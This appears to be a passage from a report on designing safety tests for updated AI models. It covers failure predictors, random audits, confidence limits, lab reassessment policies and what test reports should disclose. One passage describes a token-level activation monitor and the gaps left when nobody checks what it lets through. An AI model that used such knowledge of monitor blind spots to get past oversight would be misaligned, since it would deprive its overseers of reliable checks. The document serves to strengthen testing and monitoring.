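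Running both versions of the model on the same inputs separates a change in the model from a change in what users ask. The audit sample should be new each time, because developers may patch the failures it reveals, and the old sample then no longer represents the untested inputs.

In the worked example, suppose the developer can run 1,400 tests and spends 1,000 on the top group, 300 on the audit sample and 100 on the search. Because the developer is already testing the whole top group, the audit sample can come from the other 9,000 inputs. If the developer could run only 1,000 tests, the 300 audit tests would have to replace tests of the top group, and the developer would find about 33 fewer failures. That is a large loss for a team that only wants examples to fix, but it is much easier to justify for a team that will report how safe the model is.

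The right split also depends on how much the model has changed. Asgari and colleagues treat the score and the rule for spending the budget as separate parts of a test selection method, so after a large update, a developer can keep the old scores and move more of the budget into random tests. It makes sense to run some of the audit before spending most of the budget on a ranking that may no longer work.

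The search is meant to find failures that the predictor has never had examples of and that are so rare a small random sample would probably miss them. The people or programs searching should work without the ranking, and preferably use different methods from one another. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses a similar idea, since one decision-maker might have labeled a case that another left unlabeled. It also warns that the assumptions needed to recover the full error rate this way are too strong. Testers should therefore treat failures from the search as examples and leave them out of the estimated failure rate.

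### What 300 random tests can show

The 9,000 low-ranked inputs contain 80 failures, a rate of about 0.89%. A random sample of 300 contains 2.7 of them on average, but the chance that it contains none is about

$$(1 - 0.0089)^{300} \approx 0.07$$

So about one audit in 14 finds nothing, even though the predictor has missed 40% of all failures.

A tester who finds no failures in n random tests can calculate the highest failure rate p that is still plausible. The usual standard is 95% confidence, which means finding the rate at which a sample with no failures would occur only 5% of the time:

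$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 tests, the limit is 1%, or about 90 failures among the 9,000 inputs. Adding the 120 failures in the top group would bring the total to 210. The predictor's recall could therefore be as low as 57%, so the audit isn't enough to show that the predictor found nearly all the failures.

The sample has to grow quickly to support a lower limit:

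| Failure rate to rule out | Random tests needed if none fail | Random tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

The last row requires 30,000 inputs, but the worked example has only 9,000 left. If the developer ran all 9,000 and none failed, there would be no failures left to find in this pool. For future inputs of the same kind, that result would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 3,000. At the $1.43 per task mentioned earlier, 30,000 agent tasks would cost about $43,000.

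Even a model that meets the limit can easily fail this test. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, which is half the limit, 30,000 tests will produce at least one failure 78% of the time. The developer would then need to run more tests to support the same claim.

Grading errors matter more in the audit than in the top group. An automatic grader that wrongly fails 1% of good answers will add about three false failures to a sample of 300, roughly as many as there are real ones. A person should check every reported failure in the audit, which is little work when there are so few, and also read some of the answers the grader passed to find failures it missed.

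The audit samples one thirtieth of the 9,000 inputs, so each failure it finds represents 30 in the pool, and three failures suggest about 90 in total. The developer can also use the results from this random sample to correct the predictor's estimate of the overall failure rate, as AIPW does.

### Whether to keep the predictor

The table shows four possible results for a new version of the model. With the old version, the top 1,000 inputs contained 120 failures and the audit sample contained three.

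| Failures in the top 1,000 | Failures in the audit of 300 | Estimated lift | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3 | 5.7 | Keep the predictor |
| 60 | 1 | 6.7 | Keep the ranking and recalibrate |
| 60 | 12 | 1.4 | Retrain |
| 12 | 3 | 1.2 | Discard |

In the second row, the ranking still works, and the developer only has to halve the predicted probabilities. In the third row, the ranking misses most failures, but the tests have found 72 new failures that the developer can use to retrain the predictor. Each failure in the audit sample should get more weight in retraining than one in the top group. Otherwise the new predictor will mostly learn about the inputs that the old one ranked highly.

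The last row has an equally poor ranking and only 15 new failures, which is probably too few to train a replacement predictor. The developer is better off testing at random, or using a score that doesn't depend on past failures, until more failures are found.

A developer shouldn't base these decisions on small differences in lift. Three failures in an audit of 300 low-ranked inputs are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9% (at 95% confidence), so the lift in the first row could be anywhere from about 3 to 9. With a sample this size, a drop from 6 to 5 could easily be chance.

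### Test selection in software companies

Software companies face the same choice whenever a programmer changes some code, because running every automated test each time can be too slow. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (2025) credits Machalica and colleagues at Facebook with a method they called predictive test selection, which uses machine learning to choose which tests to run.

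These systems can get new labels much sooner than the bug predictors did, because a test produces a result as soon as it finishes, but they still get them only for the tests they select. A software team can solve this by running all its tests from time to time, perhaps overnight. AI developers can do the same with a fixed set of inputs, but not with everything users might ask.

The choice of features also affects how quickly a selector ages. The Difference Engine, an older system that the same paper describes, recommends tests whose past results correlate with the parts of the program that have just changed, so it has little data on new parts. The 2025 method uses the project's folder structure to estimate how close a test is to the changed files. A program can recalculate this distance after every change without data on past failures, but the distance helps only if related files are in nearby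 folders.

*SUPERNOVA* (2022) describes test selection at a video game company, where a single game can have more than 100,000 test cases. Both the number of tests and their content change during production, so the company wanted a selection system that was unbiased and quick to update. It chooses tests with a statistical model of risk and flags risky code changes with a separate machine-learning system.

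### When AI developers test an updated model again

OpenAI and Anthropic specify in their safety policies when they will reassess a model. These policies cover severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and most of the triggers for reassessment depend on how capable the model is.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly cross a capability threshold, if no existing safeguards report addresses the risks tied to that threshold. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as the release of its weights. Small updates count only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability.

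An update can change where a model fails without making it more capable. In the jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues, new safety data had this effect on models with the same pretraining. Such an update might not trigger new tests under the framework, even though refusing harmful requests is one of the safeguards OpenAI lists. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds evidence that they aren't working, but finding that evidence requires testing.

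The framework also has a version of the selective labels problem. Each covered model first goes through automated tests. If its scores stay below preset levels, an internal group may decide that no more testing is necessary. If the group wants more evidence, more expensive methods can follow, such as testing by human experts. If experts examined only models with high scores, they would miss any low-scoring model that the automated tests had underrated. OpenAI mentions periodic deeper studies to validate the automated tests, and these would work as an audit if they included models with low scores.

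OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, comes closer to testing every update. It says OpenAI may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think the risks have changed. For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update its safety report. It can leave the report unchanged if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer.

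The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 commits the company to reporting on the risks of its models every three to six months, rather than with each release. The company also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, and within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks company policies, lists a later version dated August 14, so some details may have changed.

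Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed and lower-quality tests. But a model can change several times in six months, so testing at fixed intervals can leave a failure predictor out of date. It would be safer to run a small audit after every change to the model, its filters or its tools, and a full test when the audit finds something unexpected. Researchers recommended retraining bug predictors every three months, but they based that on how fast two software projects changed, so it's no guide to how often AI developers should retrain failure predictors.

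OpenAI's rules are also changing. In August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that OpenAI would revise its Preparedness Framework. The company was still using the framework on September 1, when it rated its Astra model as having critical cybersecurity capabilities in *Path to Astra* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Developers would then need evidence during training as well as before release.

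The August announcement also describes a monitoring system that could suffer from selective labels. Small classifiers read a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more compute. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the activity it covers. OpenAI doesn't mention random checks of activity that the classifiers let through. Such checks would be useful because, as Duan found, fine-tuning often makes classifiers of this kind less accurate.

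### What a test report should disclose

OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its capability results and its reasons for releasing a model, though it may redact some of this. Anthropic promises to acknowledge each redaction and try to explain it briefly. It requires an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Neither company specifically promises to explain how its testers chose their inputs, which an outsider needs to know to judge a prioritized test.

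A useful report would include:

- the exact version of the model, with any filters and tools around it
- which models' failures the predictor learned from, and when the developer froze it
- where the pool of inputs came from and what it leaves out
- how many inputs the testers ran from the top group, the audit sample and the search, and how many failed in each
- how often the grader was wrong, based on answers that people checked
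- whether the developer patched any failures before the final count, and whether the testers then drew a new audit sample
- which changes to the model would make the results out of date

Most of these items are counts and dates, so a developer can publish them without giving attackers a list of prompts that work. Outside reviewers could see the prompts privately.

Suppose the developer in the worked example reports only that 1,000 tests found 120 failures and that a patch has fixed 108 of them. An outsider can't tell from this how many failures there were among the other inputs. If the developer adds that the top 1,000 came from a pool of 10,000, and that three of 300 random tests on the rest also failed, the outsider can estimate that the pool originally had about 210 failures, or 2.1%, and that the true rate was probably between 1.4% and 3.8%.
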